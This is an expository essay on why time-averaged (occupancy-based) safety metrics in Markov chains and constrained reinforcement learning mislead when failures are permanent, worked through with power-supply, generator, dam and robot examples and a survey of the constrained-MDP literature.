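# Occupancy-based safety metrics and one-shot irreversible catastrophes

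## The question and the vocabulary it needs

An occupancy-based safety metric measures how much of its time a system spends in states its designers regard as unsafe. These metrics are common in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They suit systems that run for a long time and move in and out of unsafe states, but are less suitable when entering an unsafe state ends the run.

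Suppose two kinds of system are each unsafe 0.1% of the time over a year. The first is a power supply that drops out for a few seconds now and then and recovers by itself. Its drop-outs add up to about eight and three quarter hours. The second is a machine that never recovers from a failure, and its 0.1% is an average over a fleet. If 1,000 such machines start on 1 January and two fail, one at the end of March and the other at the end of September, those two are dead for nine months and three months, a total of one machine-year in a thousand. The owners of the power supplies all have much the same year, but 998 of the machine owners have no unsafe time and the other two lose their machines permanently.

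Can one number describe the risk of both? An average offsets a bad month for the power supply with a good one, but with the machine nothing can offset the loss. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, uses "catastrophe" for errors that nobody can repair, and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. We need some vocabulary from probability theory to say exactly where the average goes wrong and where it does not.

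### A chain with three states

A Markov chain is a process that moves from state to state in steps, with probabilities that depend on the present state and not on how the process got there. Let the power supply have three states: normal, strained and out. From normal it stays normal with probability 0.995 and becomes strained with probability 0.005. From strained it recovers with probability 0.45, stays strained with probability 0.45 and drops out with probability 0.10. Once out, it is back to normal at the next step nine times in ten. The transition matrix holds the same numbers, one row for each present state:

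| From | to normal | to strained | to out |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0 |
| strained | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| out | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

The chain is irreducible because the supply can get from any state to any other, though not always in one step. It is also aperiodic, meaning that the possible return times to a state have no common divisor larger than one. This holds because every state can be followed by itself. Each state is recurrent, meaning that the chain returns to it with probability one.

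The stationary distribution, written π, is a set of probabilities that one further step leaves unchanged. Here it is 0.990 for normal, 0.009 for strained and 0.001 for out. We can check the last figure by adding the two ways the supply can be out at a given step. Either it was strained a step earlier and dropped out (0.009 × 0.10 = 0.0009), or it was already out and stayed out (0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001). The sum is again 0.001.

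The machine's transition matrix differs from the power supply's in one row, because the machine stays in the out state with probability one once it gets there. A state that a chain never leaves is called absorbing. Normal and strained are now transient, since the chain is no longer certain to return to them, and because the chain is finite, it will eventually leave them for good. The chain is no longer irreducible, but it still has a unique stationary distribution, which puts all its weight on out.

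The supply and the machine behave identically up to the first drop-out, so someone who watches either of them only until then cannot tell which it is. In both, a normal spell lasts 200 steps on average and a strained spell about 1.8. Two in eleven strained spells end in a drop-out, so the first drop-out comes after an average of 5.5 × 201.8, or about 1,110, steps.

Textbooks tend to pass over cases like the machine. In *Part IB Markov Chains*, notes on G. R. Grimmett's Cambridge lectures, Chua (2015) observes that a finite chain has transient states only if it can get stuck somewhere, and sets such cases aside as "not interesting". This is reasonable for studying long-run behaviour, but it means that the best-known theorems are about systems that return to states they have left.

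A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a Markov chain whose transitions depend on an agent's actions, and a policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Suppose that in the strained state the operator can either carry on, with the probabilities above, or shed load, which always returns the system to normal but loses some output. Fixing a policy turns the MDP back into an ordinary chain. "Always carry on" gives the matrix in the table, while "always shed load" gives a chain that, started from normal, never reaches the out state. A constrained MDP also limits the expected value of some quantity, often the time spent in unsafe states.

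### The ergodic theorem

The result that licenses talk of "the share of time a system is unsafe" is the ergodic theorem. For a finite irreducible chain, it says that the average of any quantity along one long run tends, with probability one and from any starting state, to the average of that quantity under the stationary distribution. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the states visited and f is the quantity of interest, then as n grows

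[f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ)] / n → Σₓ π(x) f(x).

Let f be 1 when the supply is out and 0 otherwise. The left side is then the fraction of steps on which the supply has been out, and the right side is π(out), which is 0.001.

Because the chain is finite and irreducible, the expected time to return to any state is finite. This guarantees that π exists, and π(x) is one divided by the expected return time to x. For the supply, the expected return time to out is 1,000 steps, if a drop-out that continues into the next step counts as a return after one step. Irreducibility also makes π unique, so the long-run average does not depend on the starting state. If a chain has two separate regions that it cannot leave once it enters, each region has its own stationary distribution, and the long-run average depends on which region the chain enters.

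Convergence comes from recurrence. The supply starts afresh each time it returns to normal, so its history divides into stretches that are independent and have the same probability distribution. The law of large numbers applies to these stretches as it does to coin tosses. The machine has no such repeated stretches because it never returns to normal after its drop-out.

The formula does not require aperiodicity. That condition is used in a related theorem, by which the probability that the chain is in state x at step n also tends to π(x) as n grows. Nikolov, in *Random Walks and Markov Chains*, draws a four-state chain that is in one pair of states at even steps and in the other pair at odd steps. Its step-by-step probabilities never converge, though time averages do in an irreducible chain of this type. Aperiodicity is easy to ensure because, as Chua notes, a tiny chance of staying in the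 same state is enough.

The formula holds under a weaker condition than irreducibility. If the chain has some transient states but only one set of recurrent ones, the limit still exists and is the same from every starting state. Mathematicians call such a chain a unichain. The machine is a unichain, so its long-run share of time out is well defined and equals 100%.

### Three meanings of "ergodic"

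The word "ergodic" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the power supply and the machine do not differ under all of them. It is therefore imprecise to say, as authors often do in some form, that the power supply is ergodic and the machine is not.

A chain is usually called ergodic if it is irreducible and aperiodic. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give this definition in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, though *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that ergodic theory uses the word without requiring aperiodicity. The power supply is ergodic under either definition, and the machine is not.

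Baumann and colleagues call a reward process, the sequence of rewards that an agent collects, ergodic if the long-run average for a single copy of the system equals the average across many copies at every time step. They call it asymptotically ergodic if the two averages agree in the limit of late time steps. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step spent out and 0 otherwise. A power supply that starts in the normal state is not ergodic, because no copy is out at the first step, but it is asymptotically ergodic. The machine is also only asymptotically ergodic. Each copy is out for 100% of the time in the long run, while at any given step only some copies have dropped out, but that share approaches 100% at later steps.

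Baumann and colleagues list absorbing failures among the things that break ergodicity, because such failures destroy irreducibility. But their own theorem on asymptotic ergodicity requires only an aperiodic unichain, and a machine with one absorbing state meets that requirement. Such a machine is not strictly ergodic, but asymptotic ergodicity fails only when there is more than one way to end. If the machine may also retire safely, for example, some copies finish with a long-run average of 0 and others with 1, so no single copy's average matches the mean across copies. If the machine has only one possible end, the time average and the average across copies agree in the limit. The problem is that this limit is the same whether the machine lasts a day or a century. This argument does not cover rewards that are non-ergodic for other reasons, such as gains that multiply.

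The third meaning applies to the MDP as a whole, and authors disagree about whether the condition must hold for every policy or only for some policy. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) calls an MDP ergodic if every stationary policy (one that does not change with time) produces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes* also requires irreducibility under every stationary policy, but not aperiodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, require only that from any state, some policy leads to any other. Most authors call such an MDP communicating, and *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) describes the difference between ergodic and communicating as "every" policy versus "some" policy.

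Whether ergodicity is defined by what "every" policy does or what "some" policy does matters a good deal for safety. If every policy yields an irreducible chain, then every policy keeps returning to every state, including the unsafe ones, and no policy can avoid failure for ever. So if an operator can keep the power supply running by shedding load, the MDP is not ergodic in the "every" sense. If only some policy has to yield an irreducible chain, the power supply is ergodic, because carrying on can lead to a drop-out and every drop-out ends. The machine is not, because no policy leads back from out. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and this meaning most closely matches the difference between the two systems.

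A weaker condition, common in proofs, gives an odder result, since the machine satisfies it only when failure is unavoidable. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), following Kallenberg, defines an MDP as weakly communicating if it has a closed set of states, each of which can be reached from every other under some policy, and all remaining states are transient under every policy. Without the option of shedding load, the machine satisfies this condition because the single state "out" is the closed set and every state before it is transient. With that option, the machine no longer satisfies it because a careful operator can stay among the working states forever.

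*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that work on continual learning, where the agent's run never ends, typically assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the data converge to it. Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when most physical systems violate it. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own. Their objection is to the mildest version of the assumption, "some policy leads back", so it also applies to the stricter versions.

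### Four questions about safety

U is the unsafe set, the states labelled as failures. In the example, it contains only the state out. A safety figure may be the answer to any of four questions about U, and much confusion comes from mistaking the answer to one for the answer to another.

Occupancy is the share of its time that the system spends in U. The ergodic theorem is about long-run occupancy, which is 0.1% for the power supply and 100% for the machine.

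*Will the system enter U at all within a stated period?* The answer is a probability that concerns only the first entry. Over 1,000 steps from normal, with the operator always carrying on, it is about 59% for both systems, since they are identical until they first drop out. Software for checking probabilistic models treats this question separately from the one about time. PRISM, a widely used model checker, has one operator for long-run probabilities and another for the probability that an event occurs. Its documentation gives as examples the long-run probability that a queue is more than 75% full and the maximum probability that a system loses more than ten messages by time T.

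*At what rate do systems that have not yet failed go on to fail?* In the example, about 0.09% of the survivors fail at each step, once the proportions of normal and strained among them have settled. This rate is again the same for both systems. It is close to the supply's occupancy of 0.1% only because the supply's failures last little more than one step. If repairs took ten times as long, occupancy would rise nearly tenfold, but the rate of first failures would not change.

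*From which states can failure still be avoided?* The answer is a set of states, and it depends more on the available actions than on past behaviour. With load shedding, an operator can keep the machine out of U forever if it starts in normal or strained. Without load shedding, failure can't be avoided from any state, because a machine that runs long enough will eventually become strained and later enter U. In both cases, a machine that has not yet failed has spent no time in U.

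## The fraction of time spent unsafe

Occupancy is a share of time, so its value depends on which steps we count and how much weight each one gets. Over a finite horizon of T steps it is the expected number of steps in the unsafe set U, divided by T. If Xₜ is the state at step t, then

O(T) = (1/T) Σₜ P(Xₜ ∈ U), for t = 1, …, T.

Long-run occupancy is the limit of O(T) as T grows. In a finite chain this limit always exists, although it may depend on the starting state. Discounted occupancy covers an endless future but gives later steps less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it is

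O(γ) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ P(Xₜ ∈ U), for t = 1, 2, ….

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, and roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) steps carry most of the weight. For the power supply, with the operator always carrying on, the three definitions give these figures:

| Steps counted | Start in normal | Start in out |
|---|---|---|
| first 10 | 0.071% | 11.2% |
| first 100 | 0.097% | 1.2% |
| first 1,000 | 0.0997% | 0.21% |
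| all, discounted with γ = 0.9 | 0.074% | 11.1% |
| all, discounted with γ = 0.99 | 0.097% | 1.2% |
| long run | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A supply that starts in the out state spends about 1.1 more steps there than it otherwise would, and those extra steps make up a smaller fraction of a longer horizon. Zhang and Ross (2021) point out in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that discounted occupancy depends on the starting state but approaches the long-run value as γ tends to 1. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) warn in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the long-run average. For example, with γ = 0.9, a supply that starts in normal would meet a limit of 0.08% on discounted occupancy, although in the long run it is out for 0.1% of the time.

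### From average cost to a linear programme

Suppose that each step has a cost c(s, a), which depends on the state s and the action a. Let x(s, a) be the expected fraction of steps on which the system is in s and the agent takes a. Each such step adds c(s, a) to the total, so the expected average cost is

Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

This holds over any finite horizon, and therefore in the long-run limit. If the cost is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere, the average cost is the occupancy of U. If a strained step costs £10 and an out step £500, the power supply costs 0.009 × 10 + 0.001 × 500 = £0.59 a step in the long run. The numbers x(s, a) together form the occupancy measure, which contains no information about order. A thousand one-step drop-outs add as much to the average as one drop-out that lasts a thousand steps.

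Because average cost and average reward are both linear in x, a planner who knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy with a linear programme, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, write it out in full. If r(s, a) is the reward, P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to s′, and b the limit on average cost, the task is to maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) subject to

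- normalisation: every x(s, a) ≥ 0, and Σ x(s, a) = 1;
- balance, for every state s′: Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a);
- the cost constraint: Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ b.

The balance equations require the system to enter each state as often as it leaves. The solution also gives a policy, in which the probability of choosing action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′.

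A small example is easy to solve by hand. A generator is either working or out. While it works, the operator can run it hard, for 10 units of output and a 1.6% chance of failing at the next step, or gently, for 6 units and a 0.4% chance. When it is out it produces nothing, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.99 at each step. The owner will accept at most 1% of time out. Let h and g be the shares of time the generator runs hard and gently, and y the share of time it is out. Then

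h + g + y = 1,
0.99y = 0.016h + 0.004g,
y ≤ 0.01.

The second line is the balance equation for "out", and the one for "working" follows from it. Substituting g = 1 − h − y gives h = (0.994y − 0.004)/0.012, so the output 10h + 6g is about 4.67 + 325y. Output rises with y, so the best plan uses the whole allowance, y = 0.01. Both h and g are then 0.495, and the output is 7.92 units a step.

The operator should therefore toss a fair coin at every working step. Running hard all the time yields 9.84 units but leaves the generator out for 1.59% of the time, which exceeds the limit. Running gently all the time keeps that share to 0.40% but yields only 5.98 units. Aggarwal and colleagues note that constrained problems may require randomised policies of this kind. The slope of 325 means that raising the limit by a tenth of a percentage point adds about a third of a unit of output per step. The literature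 calls this slope the dual variable. Many learning algorithms search for its value, multiply it by the cost, and subtract the result from the reward.

### What ergodicity buys

The programme assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities. A learner has to estimate them from experience, and ergodicity helps most with this. Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, use "ergodic" only in the strict, "every policy" sense. Each policy then has a single occupancy measure, whatever the starting state, so its long-run cost is a single number.

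We can then also estimate that number from one trajectory. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues keeps a policy fixed for a long block of steps, discards the first part to reduce the influence of the starting state, and averages the cost over the rest. For the power supply, a record of 10,000 steps gives the 0.1% occupancy with a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points, and a million steps reduce the error to 0.0035. One supply drops out and recovers often enough that observing a fleet is unnecessary.

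Two quantities determine how long a learner must wait. The mixing time is the number of steps after which, from any start and under any policy, the distribution over states is close to the stationary one. Chen and colleagues count the two distributions as close when the absolute differences between them add up to no more than a quarter. They define the hitting time as the largest value of 1/μ(s) over all policies and states, where μ(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s. Under the policy of always carrying on, the power supply mixes in three steps, but 1/μ(s) for the out state is 1,000, so the hitting time is at least 1,000.

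A system can thus settle into its normal pattern long before its failures appear. Kemeny's constant is the mean number of steps needed to reach a target state, averaged over targets in proportion to their stationary shares. Zhang and Ross use it to bound how far a change of policy can shift the stationary distribution. It too can be small even when failures take a long time to appear. For the supply it is 3.9, although the mean time from normal to out is 1,110 steps, because the out state has so small a share that it contributes only 1.11 to the total.

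A finite hitting time also sets a minimum on the fraction of time spent unsafe. If the hitting time is 1,000, every policy spends at least a thousandth of its time in each unsafe state. The generator's hitting time is 248.5, because it is out of service 0.40% of the time even when run gently.

### Learning under an average-cost limit

Chen and colleagues judge a learner by two totals over T steps. Regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy that respects the limit, and violation is the sum of c(sₜ, aₜ) − b over all steps. For ergodic MDPs, their algorithm keeps regret to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and violation to a constant independent of T. In the best earlier result, both grew as T²ᐟ³.

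They also treat weakly communicating MDPs, where policies may avoid some states altogether. One efficient algorithm keeps both totals to order T²ᐟ³. Another keeps them to order √T, but nobody knows how to solve its planning step efficiently. A 1% limit allows 10,000 unsafe steps in a million. Ignoring constants, T²ᐟ³ is also 10,000, so a violation of that order could double the number of unsafe steps, while one of order √T would add only 1,000.

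The constant in the ergodic case can be enormous, because it contains the cube of the hitting time divided by the square of the margin by which the safest policy beats the limit. For the generator, the formula gives about 900 billion, even without the constants and logarithms that the notation hides. Violation can never exceed T, so the owner learns nothing from the guarantee until T is larger than that. An actual learner may do far better, but the guarantee itself weakens as the unsafe state becomes rarer, because the hitting time grows.

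The definition of violation matters at least as much as its rate of growth. The sum is signed, so steps below the limit offset steps above it. A generator that is out for 2% of its first 500,000 steps and never again has a total violation of zero after a million steps against a 1% limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls this "cancel" safety and contrasts it with a "hard" measure, which adds up only the amounts above the limit. Suppose a task runs for 100 episodes, with a limit of ten unsafe steps per episode on average. If half the episodes average twenty unsafe steps and the other half have none, the signed total is zero and the hard total is 500.

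In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) do not regard offsetting as safe in practice, and they prove bounds of order √K over K episodes without it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that earlier algorithms of the same family could be fully unsafe in half of their episodes and still meet their guarantees. Under its own method, the share of episodes whose violation exceeds a chosen amount shrinks to zero. The method cannot make every episode safe, because a learner that knows neither the costs nor the transitions has to try an action to discover that it is unsafe.

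Whether offsetting is a defect depends on what the constraint limits. Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of a wireless sensor that must send as many packets as it can within a limit on average power. For the sensor, an hour of low power use does make up for an hour of high use. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* motivates its constraints with collisions in autonomous driving and harm to patients, yet it measures violation by the same signed sum. An absorbing failure leaves no later steps that could offset it.

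### Where the assumptions stand in 2026

*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the theory to learners that estimate long-run values with neural networks. The average violation falls as 1/√T, apart from approximation errors, and the algorithm does not need the mixing time as an input. But the paper still assumes strict ergodicity, which excludes any policy that stays out of the unsafe states for good.

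Other work has weakened the assumption. If every policy gives a unichain, the linear programme remains exact. In weakly communicating MDPs it may not be exact, because some solutions of the balance equations correspond to no stationary policy. For example, a solution may divide the time between two regions with no movement between them. A stationary policy that keeps visiting both regions has to cross between them occasionally, so it can approach this solution but never reach it. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* proves that these unreachable solutions do not change the best achievable reward, and that handling the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier still works. The paper leaves open the multichain case, where a policy may produce several recurrent sets and the starting state or chance determines which one the system ends in.

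Yu and colleagues have since closed the gap left by Chen and colleagues. Theirs is the first efficient algorithm whose regret and violation both grow as √T in weakly communicating MDPs. It adds the running total of past violation to the state. The penalty for further violation rises with this total, up to a ceiling, and disappears when the total is negative. A learner with a negative total can therefore violate the constraint without penalty until the total rises above zero. Yu and colleagues assume that some optimal stationary policy has the same long-run reward and cost from every starting state, which excludes problems where an early accident permanently changes what is achievable.

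Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, bound the number of samples needed for constrained multichain MDPs in terms of how long the system can remain in transient states. They assume a simulator that can produce a transition from any state on request. This removes the hardest part of the problem, because the learner can study what follows a failure without actually failing.

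Their policies also show that the expected share of time can differ from the share in every individual case. At the start, they draw one deterministic policy at random and follow it forever. Applied to the generator, this would mean running it hard for life with probability 0.503 and gently for life otherwise. Expected output is again 7.92 units and expected time out is again 1%, as with the coin toss at every step. But about half of the generators are out for 1.59% of the time and the rest for 0.40%, so none is out for 1%.

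For unconstrained problems, *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the first analysis of gradual policy improvement in the multichain setting, tracking visits to recurrent and transient states separately. A simpler approach is to alter the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that adding a small probability of returning to the initial distribution from every state makes an MDP unichain and aperiodic. If that probability is 1 − γ, the long-run occupancy of the altered chain equals the discounted occupancy of the original one. This change is harmless for a simulation that restarts anyway, but it adds recoveries to a model of a physical machine that will never happen in reality.

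### Specifying the share of time in each state

Steady-state planning specifies what a policy must achieve as limits on the long-run share of time spent in given states. In *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020) set a lower limit l and an upper limit u for a set of states, and look for a policy that keeps the share of time in the set between the two. For a safety limit, l is 0 and u is small. They mention aircraft maintenance as an application, where planners must keep the long-run failure rate of components below a threshold.

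*Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) mainly contributes a way to handle several recurrent sets, for which the simple balance equations are not enough. In its three-state example, the system moves from the first state to the second with probability 0.6 or to the third with probability 0.4, and never leaves the state it reaches. The balance equations require only that the shares of time spent in the second and third states add up to one. If the third state is unsafe and the limit is 10%, a planner could set that state's share to 0.1, satisfy every equation and report success, although 40% of runs end there.

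An older remedy, which Atia and colleagues trace to Denardo and Fox and to Kallenberg, adds a second set of variables, y(s, a), for the passage through transient states. The added equations make the solution depend on the starting distribution. In the example, they require y to be 1 in the first state, so the second and third states get their correct shares of 0.6 and 0.4.

When the agent has a choice of actions and the planner limits the shares, the computed policy can also violate a limit that the programme's solution satisfies. Atia and colleagues describe a solution that divides the time equally between two states in which the agent can remain, but the policy computed from it stays in the first state for ever. They avoid this by restricting the search to policies that preserve the recurrent sets of the MDP, and they prove that these policies produce the shares in the programme. They can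 also limit the expected number of visits to transient states, which long-run shares do not measure.

The shares are still averages over runs. In one of their test problems, an agent on a large frozen island can move to either of two small islands but cannot return. The specification requires the agent to spend at least 25% of its time at the log sites of each small island. An agent that settles on one small island spends no time on the other in the long run, so the plan can meet both requirements only on average.

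Velasquez and colleagues combine steady-state limits with temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never enter a dangerous state" or "keep returning to base". A robot that visits base every ten steps and one that is there at every step both satisfy "keep returning to base", but a steady-state limit can distinguish them. A small limit on time in danger still allows occasional entries, so a designer who wants to rule those out has to state the "never" requirement as well.

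### Availability and reliability

The strongest case for measuring time comes from reliability engineering. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of safety engineering, distinguish availability, the probability that a system is operational at time t, from reliability, the probability that it operates correctly up until time t. Availability is of interest mainly for equipment that someone can repair. Its long-run value is

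mean up time / (mean up time + mean down time),

where the denominator is the mean length of a cycle from one repair to the next. The formula follows from the law of large numbers, with these cycles as the independent stretches. For the power supply, the mean up time is 1,110 steps and the mean down time 1.11, so availability is 99.9%, or one minus its long-run occupancy of the out state. Its reliability over 1,000 steps is only about 41%.

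For many users, availability is more useful than reliability. Suppose a server fails on average once per 1,000 hours of operation and takes ten hours to repair. Its availability is 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. The owner can raise this to 99.5% by either doubling the time between failures or halving the repair time. Customers lose the same number of hours either way, so they have no reason to prefer one change to the other if their losses are proportional to those hours. Assuming a constant failure rate, reliability over 1,000 hours rises from 37% to 61% when the time between failures doubles but does not change when repair time halves, so an owner who looked only at reliability would see no value in faster repairs.

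This defence extends to safety when harm accumulates with time, as it does for workers exposed to noise or dust, because a time average then measures the dose. It is weaker when harm depends on how the time is distributed. For example, a hospital with a two-hour battery can survive a hundred one-hour outages but not a single outage of a hundred hours.

The fraction of time spent unsafe is an even weaker measure when harm occurs on entry to the unsafe state. Schilling (2015), in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis*, describes safety analysis as concerned only with failures that lead to a loss of safety, and safety-relevant reliability as the capability not to cause dangerous effects during a defined period. This requirement applies to the whole period, so a quick repair after a dangerous effect does not satisfy it.

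Gleirscher and Kugele connect the distinction to one that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 for computer programs. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. A repairable system with non-zero availability satisfies two liveness properties, "not always bad" and "always eventually good". In Lamport's terms, a guarantee that a system will keep returning from its unsafe states is a liveness guarantee, which the system can meet no matter how many times it enters those states.

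## What an absorbing failure does to the fraction

The machine in the three-state example never returns from its unsafe state, so its long-run occupancy is 100%. We learn almost nothing from that figure, because it is the same for every machine with a constant chance of permanent failure.

Let h be the hazard, the probability that a working machine fails at the next step, and suppose that h never changes. The machine is still working at step t with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, so its expected occupancy of the failed state over T steps is

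O(T) = 1 − (1/T) Σₜ (1 − h)ᵗ, for t = 1, …, T.

The sum cannot exceed (1 − h)/h, however large T is, so the sum divided by T tends to zero and O(T) tends to 1 for any h above zero. Long-run occupancy is therefore 100% both for a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at each step, which lasts a billion steps on average, and for a machine with a one-in-two chance, which lasts two. Their occupancies differ only in how fast they approach the limit. Over the first million steps, occupancy is 0.05% for the safer machine and 99.9999% for the other.

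This makes long-run occupancy a poor guide for choosing a policy. In the three-state example, an operator who always sheds load has an occupancy of zero. An operator who forgets to do so at one strained step in a thousand has an occupancy of 100%, the same as one who never sheds load, even though the forgetful operator's machine lasts about two million steps on average and the other's lasts 1,110. A 1% limit on long-run occupancy would rule out both of these operators, and in a plant where every policy carries some risk, it would rule out every operator.

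The same limit applies to AI agents in *SafetyDrift* (2026), which estimates how agents move between risk levels as they carry out tasks and treats a safety violation as absorbing. In its model, an agent's risk level never falls and always has some chance of rising, so every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs unsupervised forever. Agents' chances of a violation differ only over a finite horizon. Within five steps, an agent at the "mild" level commits a violation with probability 46.3%, against 29.5% for an agent at the "critical" level. The mild level is riskier over this period because an agent there has a 13% chance at each step of jumping straight to a violation, while an agent at the critical level has a 93% chance of staying there.

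The machine is nevertheless asymptotically ergodic. The proof by Baumann and colleagues relies on the fact that an aperiodic unichain approaches its limit at a geometric rate. For the machine, the share of copies still working is multiplied by 1 − h at each step, so the hazard h determines the rate of convergence, and taking the limit discards that rate.

In the paper's own example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that somebody in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route yields about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but the long-run average per step is 0 on the direct route and 4 on the safe one, so the average is higher on the route that most owners would want. Now suppose that the safe route carries a one-in-a-billion risk of destruction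 per trip. Both long-run averages are then zero, although the robot can expect to earn about 8,900 points in its life on the direct route and 80 billion on the safe route.

This result does not require a constant hazard, but the hazard must not fall too quickly. If it is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, exactly half of the machines never fail. The long-run fraction of time unsafe is 0 for those machines and 1 for the rest.

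### Several possible endings

The same split appears whenever a system can end in more than one way. Suppose an operation permanently cures a patient with probability 95% and kills the patient with probability 5%. The expected long-run fraction of time dead is 5%, but each patient's own fraction is either 0 or 1. A power supply that is out 5% of the time has the same score, but every owner of one is without power close to 5% of the time.

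Atia and colleagues give the general rule. If a system starts in a transient state, the long-run share of time it spends in a recurrent state is the probability of ending in that state's class, multiplied by the share of time it spends in the state once it is in the class. Suppose a company builds a new installation that has a 5% chance of failing permanently and otherwise, like the power supply, is out 0.1% of the time. The expected long-run fraction of time out is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 5.095%. Repairable outages account for only about a fiftieth of this, but a reader cannot work that out from the total alone.

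If a system eventually either fails permanently or ends safely, its long-run occupancy of failure is the probability that it ever fails, but does not show when. A machine that has a 0.1% chance of failing and a 1.9% chance of retiring safely at each step ends in failure 5% of the time. If both chances are a thousand times smaller, the figure is still 5%, but the machine works for 50,000 steps on average instead of 50, which matters to anyone who benefits from it while it works.

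Limiting the risk of each gamble does not limit the total risk. Fourteen gambles in a row, each with a 5% chance of permanent failure, have a 51% chance of ending in failure. An operator who never stops taking such gambles will eventually fail permanently, so the failed state's long-run occupancy is 100%.

### A catastrophe that lasts one step

Suppose an engineer modeling a dam defines the unsafe set as "flood wave in the valley". If the dam bursts, the wave passes in one step. Afterwards the reservoir is empty, nobody rebuilds the dam, and the system never returns to the unsafe set. The flood state is transient, because the system can visit it only once, and a transient state has a long-run share of zero. A dam certain to burst tomorrow therefore has the same long-run occupancy as one that will never burst. Over the first 1,000 steps, the occupancy for the dam that bursts is 0.1%, the same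 as the power supply's long-run figure.

Researchers sometimes build such models on purpose. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, split a permanent failure into two states for mathematical convenience. A two-legged robot that falls, for example, spends one step in a state that costs 1, then moves to a "fictitious" absorbing state that costs nothing. Their method adds up discounted costs, so the one-step cost counts. If an algorithm instead limited long-run average cost in the same model, every policy would satisfy every limit, including a policy that makes the robot fall at once.

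The opposite convention is just as common. *EigenSafe* (2025), a framework for assessing robot safety, treats the first exit from the safe set as a permanent failure and counts everything the robot does afterwards as unsafe. Under this convention, the dam that bursts tomorrow has a long-run occupancy of 100%. The physical events are the same in both models, so the difference between 0 and 100% comes entirely from how the modeller labels the time after the failure.

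Counting visits, as Atia and colleagues do for transient states, avoids the problem. The dam can burst only once, so the expected number of visits to the flood state equals the probability that it ever bursts.

### Discounting as a random deadline

Discounted occupancy can distinguish one hazard from another even when failure is permanent, because early steps keep their weight. Count the start as step 0 and give step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. A machine that fails at step τ is in the unsafe set at step τ and at every later step, and these weights add up to

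(1 − γ)(γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + γ^(τ+2) + …) = γ^τ.

The discounted occupancy is therefore the expected value of γ^τ, where a machine that never fails contributes zero. (The earlier definition gave no weight to step 0, which makes the figure larger by a factor of 1/γ.)

This expected value is also a probability. Suppose that, before each step, the whole process has a 1 − γ chance of stopping for reasons unrelated to the machine. It then reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so γ^τ is the probability that it is still running when the failure is due. Discounted occupancy is the probability that the machine fails before the process stops. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) also relates discounting to a horizon drawn at random from a geometric distribution.

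Wagener and colleagues get the same number with a different model. They assign a cost of 1 once, at step τ, and discount it to γ^τ. Their constraint keeps the expected discounted cost below a tolerated failure probability δ. They prove that this expected cost is a weighted average of the probabilities of failing within each possible horizon, with less weight on longer horizons. Assigning the cost to one step or to all later steps gives the same result here, provided that the modeller multiplies by 1 − γ only in the second case.

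If the hazard h is constant, the expected value of γ^τ is γh/(1 − γ + γh). For γ = 0.99, this is about 98% when h is 0.5, 0.98% when h is 0.0001, and one in ten million when h is one in a billion.

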